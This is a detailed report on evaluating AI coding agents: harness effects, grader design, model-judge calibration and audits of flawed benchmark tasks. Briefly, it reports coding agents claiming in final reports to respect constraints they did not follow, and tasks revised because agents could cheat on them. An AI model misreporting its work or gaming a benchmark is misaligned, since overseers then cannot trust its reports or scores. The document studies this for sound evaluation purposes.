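The limit can also be the model's context window, which is how much text it can read at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model. The control kept every command and its output in the conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other configuration shortened older outputs once the window was half full, always leaving the latest four intact. In one trial it cut an output from 26,684 characters to 512. It also warned the model when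 it kept repeating a failing command, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. With a window of 20,480 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the control solved 43 tasks and the other configuration solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two were nearly equal. Lewis did not test the changes separately, so shortening may not explain the whole difference, but the harness matters more when the window is small.

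When limits are generous and the model is strong, changing the harness usually makes little difference. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. They also repeated runs to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the verdict on 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Repeating a run also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

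Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of task 32%. But these models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to improve the results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used harder tasks, each a chain of successive requests. Kimi K3 succeeded on them only about half the time in mini-SWE-agent. None of three fuller harnesses improved the results of any of the four models, and in five of the twelve comparisons the fuller harness did measurably worse.

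Some pairings of model and harness are exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, probably because of another limit, the one on response length. When a response was cut off for being too long, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 trials that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, and Liu and Han have no such explanation for that lead. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the model Inkling solved 84.1% of tasks in a harness called Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode, and there is no obvious explanation for that difference either.

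Many published gaps between harnesses are harder to interpret. Epoch AI reports that the choice of harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the suite's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han object that almost all such figures come from a single run in each harness. Some also depend on the quality of the adapter that connects the harness to the suite. They cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. If an unfamiliar harness scores very low, a team should probably check the adapter first.

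Harnesses differ more consistently in cost. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. For the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, the costs per trial were within 10% of each other. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. Those token counts came from the harnesses themselves, which may count differently, so this gap is less trustworthy than the smaller ones.

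### A common harness or each model's best one

An evaluator comparing models can put them all in one harness or run each in the harness that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends using a common, simple harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A common harness isolates the model's effect on the results and lets readers compare new results with old ones as long as the harness stays the same.

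But the choice of a common harness still affects how models compare. Devstral-2 beats Qwen3-32B by 47 points in nano-agent and by 11 in R2E-Gym, even though both models had the same tools in each comparison. A simple harness avoids favoring the company that built a more elaborate one, but it can still penalize a model that learned to use different tools or needs more steps than the harness allows.

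Testing each model in its best harness comes closer to what customers get, since people who pay for Claude or GPT models often use them through the developer's own tool. But the result is for the model and harness together, and nobody can tell how much of it is due to the model. Developers can also keep adjusting a harness until the score on a particular suite goes up, and those changes may not help with other tasks. Finding the best harness for each model also takes work, and a model will look worse than it is if its evaluator puts in less effort.

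The choice of harness matters most for small models and for models trained in one particular harness. An evaluator who can afford it should test a model in both a common harness and its developer's own, as Epoch AI now does for some models. If the model does much better in its developer's harness, the transcripts from the common harness may show that it ran into a limit, which is often easy to raise.

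Anthropic advises that the agent in an evaluation should work roughly as it does in production. A team that sells a coding agent should therefore test new models in its own harness, even if public leaderboards use a different one. Qwen3.8-27B would score 8 or 9 points lower for a team that uses OpenCode than for one that uses Claude Code, and each score would be accurate for that team's product.

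Readers need to know which harness an evaluator used. *Position* (2026) recommends that leaderboards record the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment, a short code that changes if anything in the environment does. A complete record would also include the memory, time and step limits, because a hash of the image does not cover settings that the evaluator applies when the container starts.

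## How a solution is graded

When a trial ends, one or more graders decide whether it succeeded. Anthropic illustrates most kinds of grader with a single task, in which the agent has to fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. Tests check that the program now rejects empty and missing passwords. Static analysis tools scan the code for style, type and security errors without running it. A state check looks for an "auth_blocked" entry in the security log, a language model grades the code's quality with a rubric, and another check looks for certain tool calls in the transcript. Real suites usually need only the tests and the rubric. Anthropic generally advises using deterministic graders (ones that always give the same verdict on the same work) where possible, language models where necessary, and people to check the other graders.

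### Graders that run or scan the code

Tests check only what the program does with the inputs their author chose. Running them takes little effort, but someone first has to write them and build an environment. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that a team wanting to test agents on its own repositories can't know in advance how much work this will take.

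A test suite can pass a wrong solution when no test covers the broken case, and fail a correct one when a check is too exact. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. One problem was that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the grading and task errors and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

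Static analysis and scope checks take almost no compute, but a patch can satisfy every style and type rule without fixing the bug. Scope checks compare the files and number of lines changed with set limits, so they may reject a good solution that needed one more file. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a private suite from the company Cognition that uses both methods on tasks from the maintainers of open-source projects. The suite also grades the tests that the agent wrote by running them on the original code, where they should fail because the bug is still present. A test that fails on any code would also meet this requirement, so the check needs a second run on the repaired code.

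State checks inspect files, databases and settings after the agent has finished, so they suit tasks whose answer is not a code change. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared hand-written state checks with grading by a language model on 120 tasks in which agents operated desktop software. The state checks agreed with people on 113 tasks, and the language model agreed with people on 95. The model had to work from screenshots that showed only part of a terminal, while the checks could read the state directly. However, someone has to write a new check for each task, and the check will miss any damage its author did not think of.

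### Behavior and implementation

A test of behavior gives Django's username validator an invalid name and checks that the validator rejects it. A test of implementation checks that the code is written in a particular way, for example that the validator's pattern matches the one in the official fix. People writing tests can miss the difference. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 60 patches for Django tasks that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but failed a stricter set. On rechecking, they found that seven of the 60 had failed only because the stricter tests required a detail of the official fix that the bug report did not specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message.

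FrontierCode tries to avoid such false fails with a tool that uses a language model to adapt the tests or the program to the names the agent chose, then runs the tests as usual. This lets one set of tests accept many designs, but it also makes the grader less predictable, since the model could edit away a real error along with a harmless difference.

Some tasks require a particular implementation. One FrontierCode task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so a test of behavior could not detect the difference, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer's rubric rejects this solution, which seems fair because the instruction says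 to use the function for every warning.

### The result and the path

Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced, because it finds requiring particular tool calls in a particular order too rigid. For example, a grader that required agents to run Django's existing tests would have failed System A, even though its fix for the username bug was correct.

A grader should still use the transcript to count steps and tokens, or to check whether the agent followed an instruction about how to work. It should judge by the agent's actions, not the agent's account of them. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents obey constraints, reports that its model judge was more lenient than people when an agent acknowledged a constraint in its final report but did not act on it. If the constraint is about which files the agent may change, a simple check can replace the judge. *AgentLens* (2026)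 describes one that fails any trial in which the agent changed a file outside a permitted list.

### Partial credit

SWE-bench counts a task as solved only if every test passes. Scoring by the share of tests passed would be much worse, because most of the tests only check that the agent has not broken anything. On the median task, 51 of the 52 tests pass from the start, so an agent that did nothing would score 98%.

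Partial credit makes more sense when each criterion stands for a separate part of the request. For *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 43 tasks from company codebases, with 750 criteria in all. Each criterion earns full, half or no credit. A task counted as completed if the agent scored at least 95 out of 100 and did not entirely miss any criterion. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.1 points but completed only six tasks. An agent can have a high average and still complete few tasks because each task has about 17 criteria on average. With an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, an agent would meet all 17 only about one time in six.

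The average score and the completion rate can also rank agents differently. Qwen3.7-Max completed three tasks with an average score of 66.7 in the common harness, and five tasks with an average of 65.7 in its developer's own harness. The two-task difference could easily be luck. But the completion rate is more useful to a team that wants finished work, while the average helps show whether an agent is getting closer to completing its tasks.

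Partial credit can also reward code that merely looks right. To check their grader, Liu and colleagues submitted patches with the expected names but empty function bodies. The grader gave full credit on none of the criteria, but half credit on three. FrontierCode limits this problem by dividing its criteria into blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change, and lesser points of quality. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker and otherwise gets a weighted score.

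### Language models with rubrics

The simplest model grader reads the task and the patch and gives a verdict. It needs no tests or environment, but early versions were inaccurate. According to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4-turbo, the best model tested, accepted wrong code in half of the cases. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) had models pick the better of two solutions. Those that did not reason at length before answering were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the judges' error to the order in which the two solutions are shown, so an evaluator who compares solutions in pairs should show each pair in both orders.

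Recent models are much better judges, though they can make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct solutions. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested judges on solutions to competition problems and asked them to support each rejection with an input on which the code fails. On hard problems, 92% of the solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted were correct, but it accepted only 68% of the correct solutions, compared with 94% on easy problems.

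A rubric breaks the verdict into smaller questions. In Gerek and colleagues' method, an agent explores the repository as it was before the change and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, with no tools and no access to the repository, marks whether the patch meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Writing the rubric costs a median of $0.25, and judging a patch costs half a cent.

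Gerek and colleagues compared these scores with test results for 7,291 patches from SWE-bench Verified. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the rubric score ranked the passing one higher about 83% of the time. That is reliable enough to rank systems over many tasks, but not to decide whether a single trial succeeded. Some disagreements came from bad tests, and others from a bad rubric criterion or from the judge missing a defect that stopped the code from running. Patches that resembled the reference solution also scored higher than other passing patches, even though the instructions for writing rubrics were to allow any correct approach.

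### Agents that inspect the code

A model with tools can open other files, run the program and write its own tests. Cursor grades CursorBench with agents of this kind, and Jain lists cheaper grading among the company's remaining needs. Shen and colleagues tested such graders by having three Claude models each review 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. After the recheck, 55 of the patches counted as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers had the bug report and the repository but no internet access. Each model worked at several effort settings, which control how much it does before it answers.

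| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, and Opus got nearly all of its benefit at medium effort. Haiku at medium effort had the highest rate of false fails, 20%.

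These acceptance rates probably overstate the problem. All the wrong patches had already passed one set of tests, so they were harder to catch than ordinary failures. The stricter tests may also have demanded more than the bug reports did. A model that compared the failing tests with the bug reports rated the tested behavior as not required for 32 of the 55 wrong patches and as clearly required for only six. Reviewers may therefore have been right to accept some of these patches.

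Shen and colleagues also found signs that Opus had memorized many of the official fixes in training. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where this memorization seemed to matter, and 46% in the others. Harder patches could explain some of the gap, but a grader that has memorized one fix may also accept a wrong patch too readily because it resembles that fix.

### People

People can judge things that no test covers, such as whether the next person to change the code will understand it. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree more than one might expect. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three raters at Google judged 52 patches that had passed their tests, each using a rubric they had written themselves. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1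 is complete agreement. They differed over the cause of the bug and whether unnecessary changes were acceptable.

The rubric affected the verdicts more than the rater did. When a rater judged the same patches again using a colleague's rubric, agreement with their own earlier verdicts, measured by kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49. Agreement between two raters who used the same rubric was higher, between 0.53 and 0.84.

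Long transcripts are even harder to grade. AgentLens describes grading them by hand as exhausting and error-prone. It also reports an impression from informal trials that a model agreed with the human graders at least as well as they agreed with each other.

### Calibrating a model grader

A team can check whether a model grader is trustworthy by having people grade a sample of the same work and comparing the verdicts. The sample does not have to be huge. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a sample of 244 patches that engineers had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers collected 200 gradings from people and from three candidate models before choosing their grader.

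Anthropic recommends writing a separate rubric for each quality, such as correctness or readability, and grading each one with a separate model call. There is strong evidence that rubrics make graders more consistent. In an experiment for *PrismaCoder* (2026) on 100 samples, agreement between models and people was 0.30 to 0.51 when both gave a single overall score and 0.86 to 0.92 when both used a rubric, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that the consistency of six model judges was 0.89 when they were given only an official answer, 0.88 with a full rubric, and 0.63 with neither. Without an answer to compare against, a judge has to solve the problem itself.

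Graders that agree with each other can still be wrong if they use the same bad rubric. At Google, a language model drafted rubrics for 50 bugs from the bug reports and official fixes, and people had to revise 44 of the rubrics. Most of the edits deleted unnecessary requirements, and ten rubrics followed the official fix too closely. The judge model recognized 66% of valid patches with the drafts and 93% with the revised rubrics. Spending half an hour deleting criteria may therefore improve grading more than using a better judge model, and the revised rubric can be reused for every later patch for that bug.

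Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, instead of making something up. Each "Unknown" then goes to a person or a slower grader. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this extra step is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict would be worse than the added work.

The last step is to measure how well the judge agrees with people, and the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. In *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025), a model judge agreed with people on 77.7% of code changes. But the judge approved 94% of the changes and the people approved 80%, so two graders approving at random at those rates would have agreed about 76% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.047, so the judge's verdicts were almost useless as a substitute for people's. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate either. The SWE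 Atlas judge gave the same answer in all five repeats on 99.2% of items, but a judge that passed everything would also be consistent. Adding more judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

Reporting the two kinds of error separately is more useful. The Google judge, with revised rubrics, accepted 22 of 71 invalid patches (31%) and rejected about 3 of 44 valid ones (7%), so a team could rely on its rejections and have people review the patches it accepts. A judge can't be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, and 14 of the 22 invalid patches it accepted had also divided the human raters. Kappa between the judge and the human consensus was 0.57 overall but 0.75 on the patches where the raters had been unanimous. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends this kind of breakdown, comparing the judge with individual people at each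 level of human consensus.

### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose that an agent truly solves a share p of the tasks. The grader accepts a share a of the wrong solutions and rejects a share b of the correct ones. Passes then come from two sources, the correct solutions that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that it lets through:

observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

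Suppose a grader passes a fraction a of incorrect solutions and fails a fraction b of correct ones. An agent that correctly solves a fraction p of tasks then has an expected score of a + (1 − a − b)p. If two agents face the same error rates, the first a cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b).

In a sample of SWE-bench Pro trials, Datacurve found that grading accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat. At those rates, an agent that truly solves 50% of the tasks appears to solve 42%, and one that solves 60% appears to solve 49%. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.75, so a team would need about twice as many tasks to distinguish it from chance. A perfect agent would score 76%, and one that got everything wrong would score 8.5%. The errors inflate the scores of agents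 that truly solve less than about 26% of the tasks and lower the scores of agents that solve more.

A team that knows a and b can recover p as (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when a and b are estimated from human labels, and how to account for the uncertainty of those estimates. With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and an observed rate of 50%, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way after 200 human labels, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of trials.

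All of this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose that one model solves 60% of the tasks but scores 49%, as above. A second model solves 55%, but its code resembles the reference solutions more closely, so the grader rejects only 10% of its correct solutions. The second model will score 53% and appear better.

A grader can contradict the task's instructions. In some tasks from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the agent was told to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Anthropic reports that Claude lost credit for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated target did better. Scores can also depend on which model does the grading. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) graded 30 trials with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored code from Anthropic's models 0.67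 points higher than Claude did, and code from Google's models 1.08 points higher, although with so few trials the difference between those gaps may be chance.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a model judge reversed the ranking of two models, though on biology questions rather than code. One small model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the judge made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. For a coding suite, that means having people label a sample of every model's patches, including those from each newly released model.

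## What audits found wrong with tasks and tests

Developers check a suite's tasks before releasing it, but the most thorough checks have usually come later, when scores stopped rising and people looked for the reason. Several audits published between December 2025 and July 2026 found serious faults in suites that experts had already screened. Their headline percentages are easy to misread because one covers only the hardest tasks in a suite, others cover all the tasks, and some are shares of trials rather than tasks.

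### The tasks that o3 kept failing

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It ran its model o3 on the suite 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

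The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need, which OpenAI called narrow tests. In another 26, the tests check for behavior that isn't in the description, which OpenAI called wide tests. The remaining seven have assorted other problems.

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who fixed this added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. The user hadn't mentioned that name, and a correct fix doesn't need a function called that. If an agent solves the problem without one, the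 test file stops with an import error before any of its tests run.

The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The task description covers only this missing zero, but the pull request behind the task fixed three issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's trials, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, which were not in the description.

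The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them. A task whose tests reject correct code will nearly always end up in such a group. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests must accept at least one natural solution. If none of those 362 has a flaw, the rate for the whole suite is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

The real rate is probably higher, because tests can also be so weak that they accept incomplete solutions. The engineers would never have seen tasks with such tests, because o3 would have passed them consistently. The audit therefore provides good evidence about false fails but very little about false passes.

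All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screening, in which three developers independently reviewed each task for these same kinds of fault. One likely reason they missed so many is that a reviewer who reads a test next to the official fix sees that the two match, and has to think of a different correct solution to notice that the test would reject it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead in the post that reported these findings, but the recommendation lasted five months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro to July 2026.

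This time OpenAI started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, agents made several independent passes over each task, and a researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. The agents had each task's repository and environment, so they could run the tests and look at how other models had failed. They needed the repository to judge whether a gap in the task description was a real flaw, because an agent attempting the task can often fill such a gap by reading the surrounding code. In all, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the suite, were judged broken.

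In the second review, five software engineers examined each task. They assessed the description, the tests and the gold patch before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the suite is broken lies between the two results.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main kinds. It renamed two of its earlier categories, changing "narrow tests" to overly strict tests and "wide tests" to underspecified prompts. The second new name describes the same mismatch between prompt and tests, but places the fault in the prompt instead of the tests.

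| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require one particular implementation | False fail | Pylint's `get_annotation` |
| Underspecified prompt | The description omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer | False fail | SymPy's two unmentioned issues |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested change | False pass | A username test that tries only one invalid name |
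| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | False fail | An instruction to reach a score when the grader requires a higher one |

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the first review's categories in 74% of cases. The largest disagreement was about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% in the first review. When a test wrongly rejects a solution, reviewers can investigate the failed attempt, but they can find a missing test only by thinking of what else the code should do.

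Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI also doesn't report including any tasks known to be sound, which would have shown how often its reviewers call a good task broken. The reviewers knew the filter had already flagged each task as suspicious, which may have made them stricter.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the result some independent support. It describes an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or because their tests expected details such as the exact class names of the official fix. OpenAI's figures also include low-coverage tasks, which are easy to pass. Leaving those out gives 23.3% of the suite in the first review and 24.7% in the second, close to the top of the post's range. The audits therefore agree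 fairly well on how many tasks are unfair to the agent, but the number with tests that are too weak is much less certain.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It said most of the problems arose because the tasks came from pull requests, and it called for experienced developers to write new suites specifically for evaluation. Deng and colleagues had foreseen the problem when they built SWE-bench Pro, so they rewrote the task descriptions and reviewed the tests. This surely removed some flaws, but many remained.

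Scale AI doesn't seem to have answered the audits directly, and the LessWrong post says its author raised the problem in the suite's code repository and got no reply. But a February maintenance note in Deng and colleagues' repository says they removed some outdated tests, including ones that only worked if the year was 2025, and some tests they had never meant to include. SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired edition by Dan and colleagues, changes much more.

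### Counting wrong verdicts

Datacurve published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro in May 2026, together with its new suite, DeepSWE. It counted trials with wrong verdicts rather than broken tasks. The two counts differ because a task with a strict test can still give the right verdict when an agent happens to choose the expected function name, or when the agent's code really is wrong.

Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each suite and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 trials per suite. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its judgment with the suite's own result.

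For SWE-bench Pro, the two error figures are 8.5% for wrong solutions that the tests accepted and 24% for correct solutions that they rejected. These are almost certainly shares of all 900 trials, which means about 77 false passes and 216 false fails. VentureBeat words them as shares of the wrong solutions and of the correct solutions, but it also reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong. If the figures were error rates within each group, the overall rate would lie between them. As shares of all trials, they add up to 32.5%, which is close to the reported total.

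This reading implies worse grading than the other one. If 60% of the solutions were correct, the tests rejected 40% of the correct solutions and accepted 21% of the wrong ones. A true gap of 10 points between two agents would then shrink to about 4 points. If 8.5% and 24% were instead the error rates within each group, the gap would shrink to 6.75 points.

The individual faults resemble those OpenAI found. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the official fix had reorganized a private helper function. An agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it, which was a valid choice, but failed because the tests tried to import something that existed only in the official version. Other tests checked too little, so some agents passed with a stub, a placeholder that doesn't implement the feature.

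The figures are less precise than they would be with 900 independent trials, because trials of the same task share its flaws. In the extreme case, where every trial of a flawed task gets the wrong verdict, the audit is equivalent to a sample of 30, and the margin of error on the 24% is about 15 points either way. The audit also used a language model as its judge, and such judges make mistakes.

For DeepSWE, the same method gave 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison because it was launching DeepSWE as a competitor to the suite it criticized, and it also chose the judge for both. The direction of the result is still believable, because Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tests to accept any implementation with the right behavior. It also published its tasks, transcripts and evaluation harness, so outsiders can check its work.

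One outsider did so within a week. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) began with the simplest check, submitting each reference solution to the tests for its own task. This requires no model, and checking all 113 tasks took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. In the first run, every solution failed. Kim reasoned that 113 independent defects were implausible, looked for a fault in what the tasks shared, and found that the rented machine lacked a plugin that the evaluation harness needs to start its containers.

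With the plugin installed, four of the 113 reference solutions still failed, and each failed again when Kim ran it alone. The four tasks involve LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub. Kim did not establish the cause, which could be a broken task, a test that fails at random, or outside software that changed after Datacurve built the environment. Until the cause is known, failing one of these tasks is weak evidence about an agent's ability.

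Kim's result is consistent with Datacurve's low error rates. Four tasks are 3.5% of the suite, and a random sample of 30 would miss all four about 29% of the time. But the result suggests that Datacurve's audit was too small to rule out a few badly broken tasks. Kim's check uses only reference solutions, so it can't reveal tests that are too strict or too weak.

### Faults that strong agents expose

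CORE-Bench, the suite built from scientific papers, shows why such faults can stay hidden for so long. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the team that runs the suite's public leaderboard, gives two causes for Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%. Moving the model from the team's standard harness to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing a ninth then raised it to 95%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the change of harness rather than from fixing faulty tasks.

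The grading faults came from how the suite set its range of acceptable answers. The range was calculated from three runs of each paper's code, to allow for rounding and random variation. For some papers the code gives exactly the same number every time, so the range shrank to a single value and the grader rejected answers that differed only in a distant decimal place. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid interpretations. The task that the team removed had become impossible because the paper's dataset was no longer at its web address. OpenAI's four categories don't cover this kind of fault, where a sound task later breaks because something it depends on changes.

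When CORE-Bench was built, the best agents solved about 20% of its tasks. The few false failures were hard to notice among so many real ones, and weak agents seldom got far enough to give a correct but unexpected answer. Later, Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code appeared to fail ten of the 45 tasks, but the agent caused only two of those failures. The CORE-Bench team concluded that automatic grading had been good enough for roughly the first 80% of the suite and that the rest needed manual checks.

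Manual checks of this kind can also make comparisons unfair when only some models receive them. On the suite's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.5 has an automatic score of 77.8% and a manually validated score of 95.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only an automatic score, 62.2%. Some of its failures may also have been grading errors, so its score is not comparable to Opus 4.5's validated score.

In the METR tasks that Anthropic criticized, the grader required a higher score than the instructions did. This fault hurt the agents that followed instructions, whereas a wrong dependency or a missing file tends to hurt every agent that attempts a task.

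When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These 55 tasks are 32% of the original suite, which is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro. However, METR was improving its tasks and may have changed some that already worked tolerably well.

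The revision also provides rare evidence of how much such faults affect a suite's conclusions. METR uses its tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. After the revision, which also added 73 tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were very wide. The estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and was still within its old range of 68 to 281 minutes. The new estimates still showed rapid progress overall, but the old figure for a single model could be far off.

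### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

By the time of OpenAI's second audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. The 30% of tasks labeled broken therefore can't all have been impossible, because then no model could have scored above 70%.

A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, so even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model passed at least 105 of them. Using the agent-assisted review's count of broken tasks instead, the minimum is 56.

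Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, since they make a task easier. But the engineers named low coverage as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, and the other review found about 30 such tasks. Excluding these, the model still passed at least 36 tasks with another kind of flaw by the engineers' count, or 26 by the other review's. These are minimums because they assume that the model solved every sound task.

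Some of the remaining passes probably come from good guesses. The Pylint tests that import `get_annotation` also import `get_visibility` from the same file. An agent that adds a function to that file and names it in the style of the existing functions could easily choose the expected name. An agent that reads the code related to a vague request may also extend its fix to cases that the description left out. Such guesses are often a sign of skill, but the same agent could make an equally sensible choice and fail the tests.

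In other cases the model has already learned the answer in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's audit had rated almost impossible. In one of them, the Django tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, so it was using what it had learned in training about the project's history.

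The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks. When a model passes a task that engineers consider nearly impossible, the model may have memorized the fix, or the engineers may have overlooked something in the repository that reveals the missing detail. It's impossible to tell which from the pass alone. The `edit_only` case is clear only because the model's reasoning happened to show where the name came from.

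Broken tasks therefore don't lower every score by the same amount. Two models with equal programming ability can get different scores because one uses conventional names more often or has memorized more of Django's release notes. This matters most near the top of a leaderboard, where models solve nearly all the sound tasks and much of the ranking depends on the broken ones.

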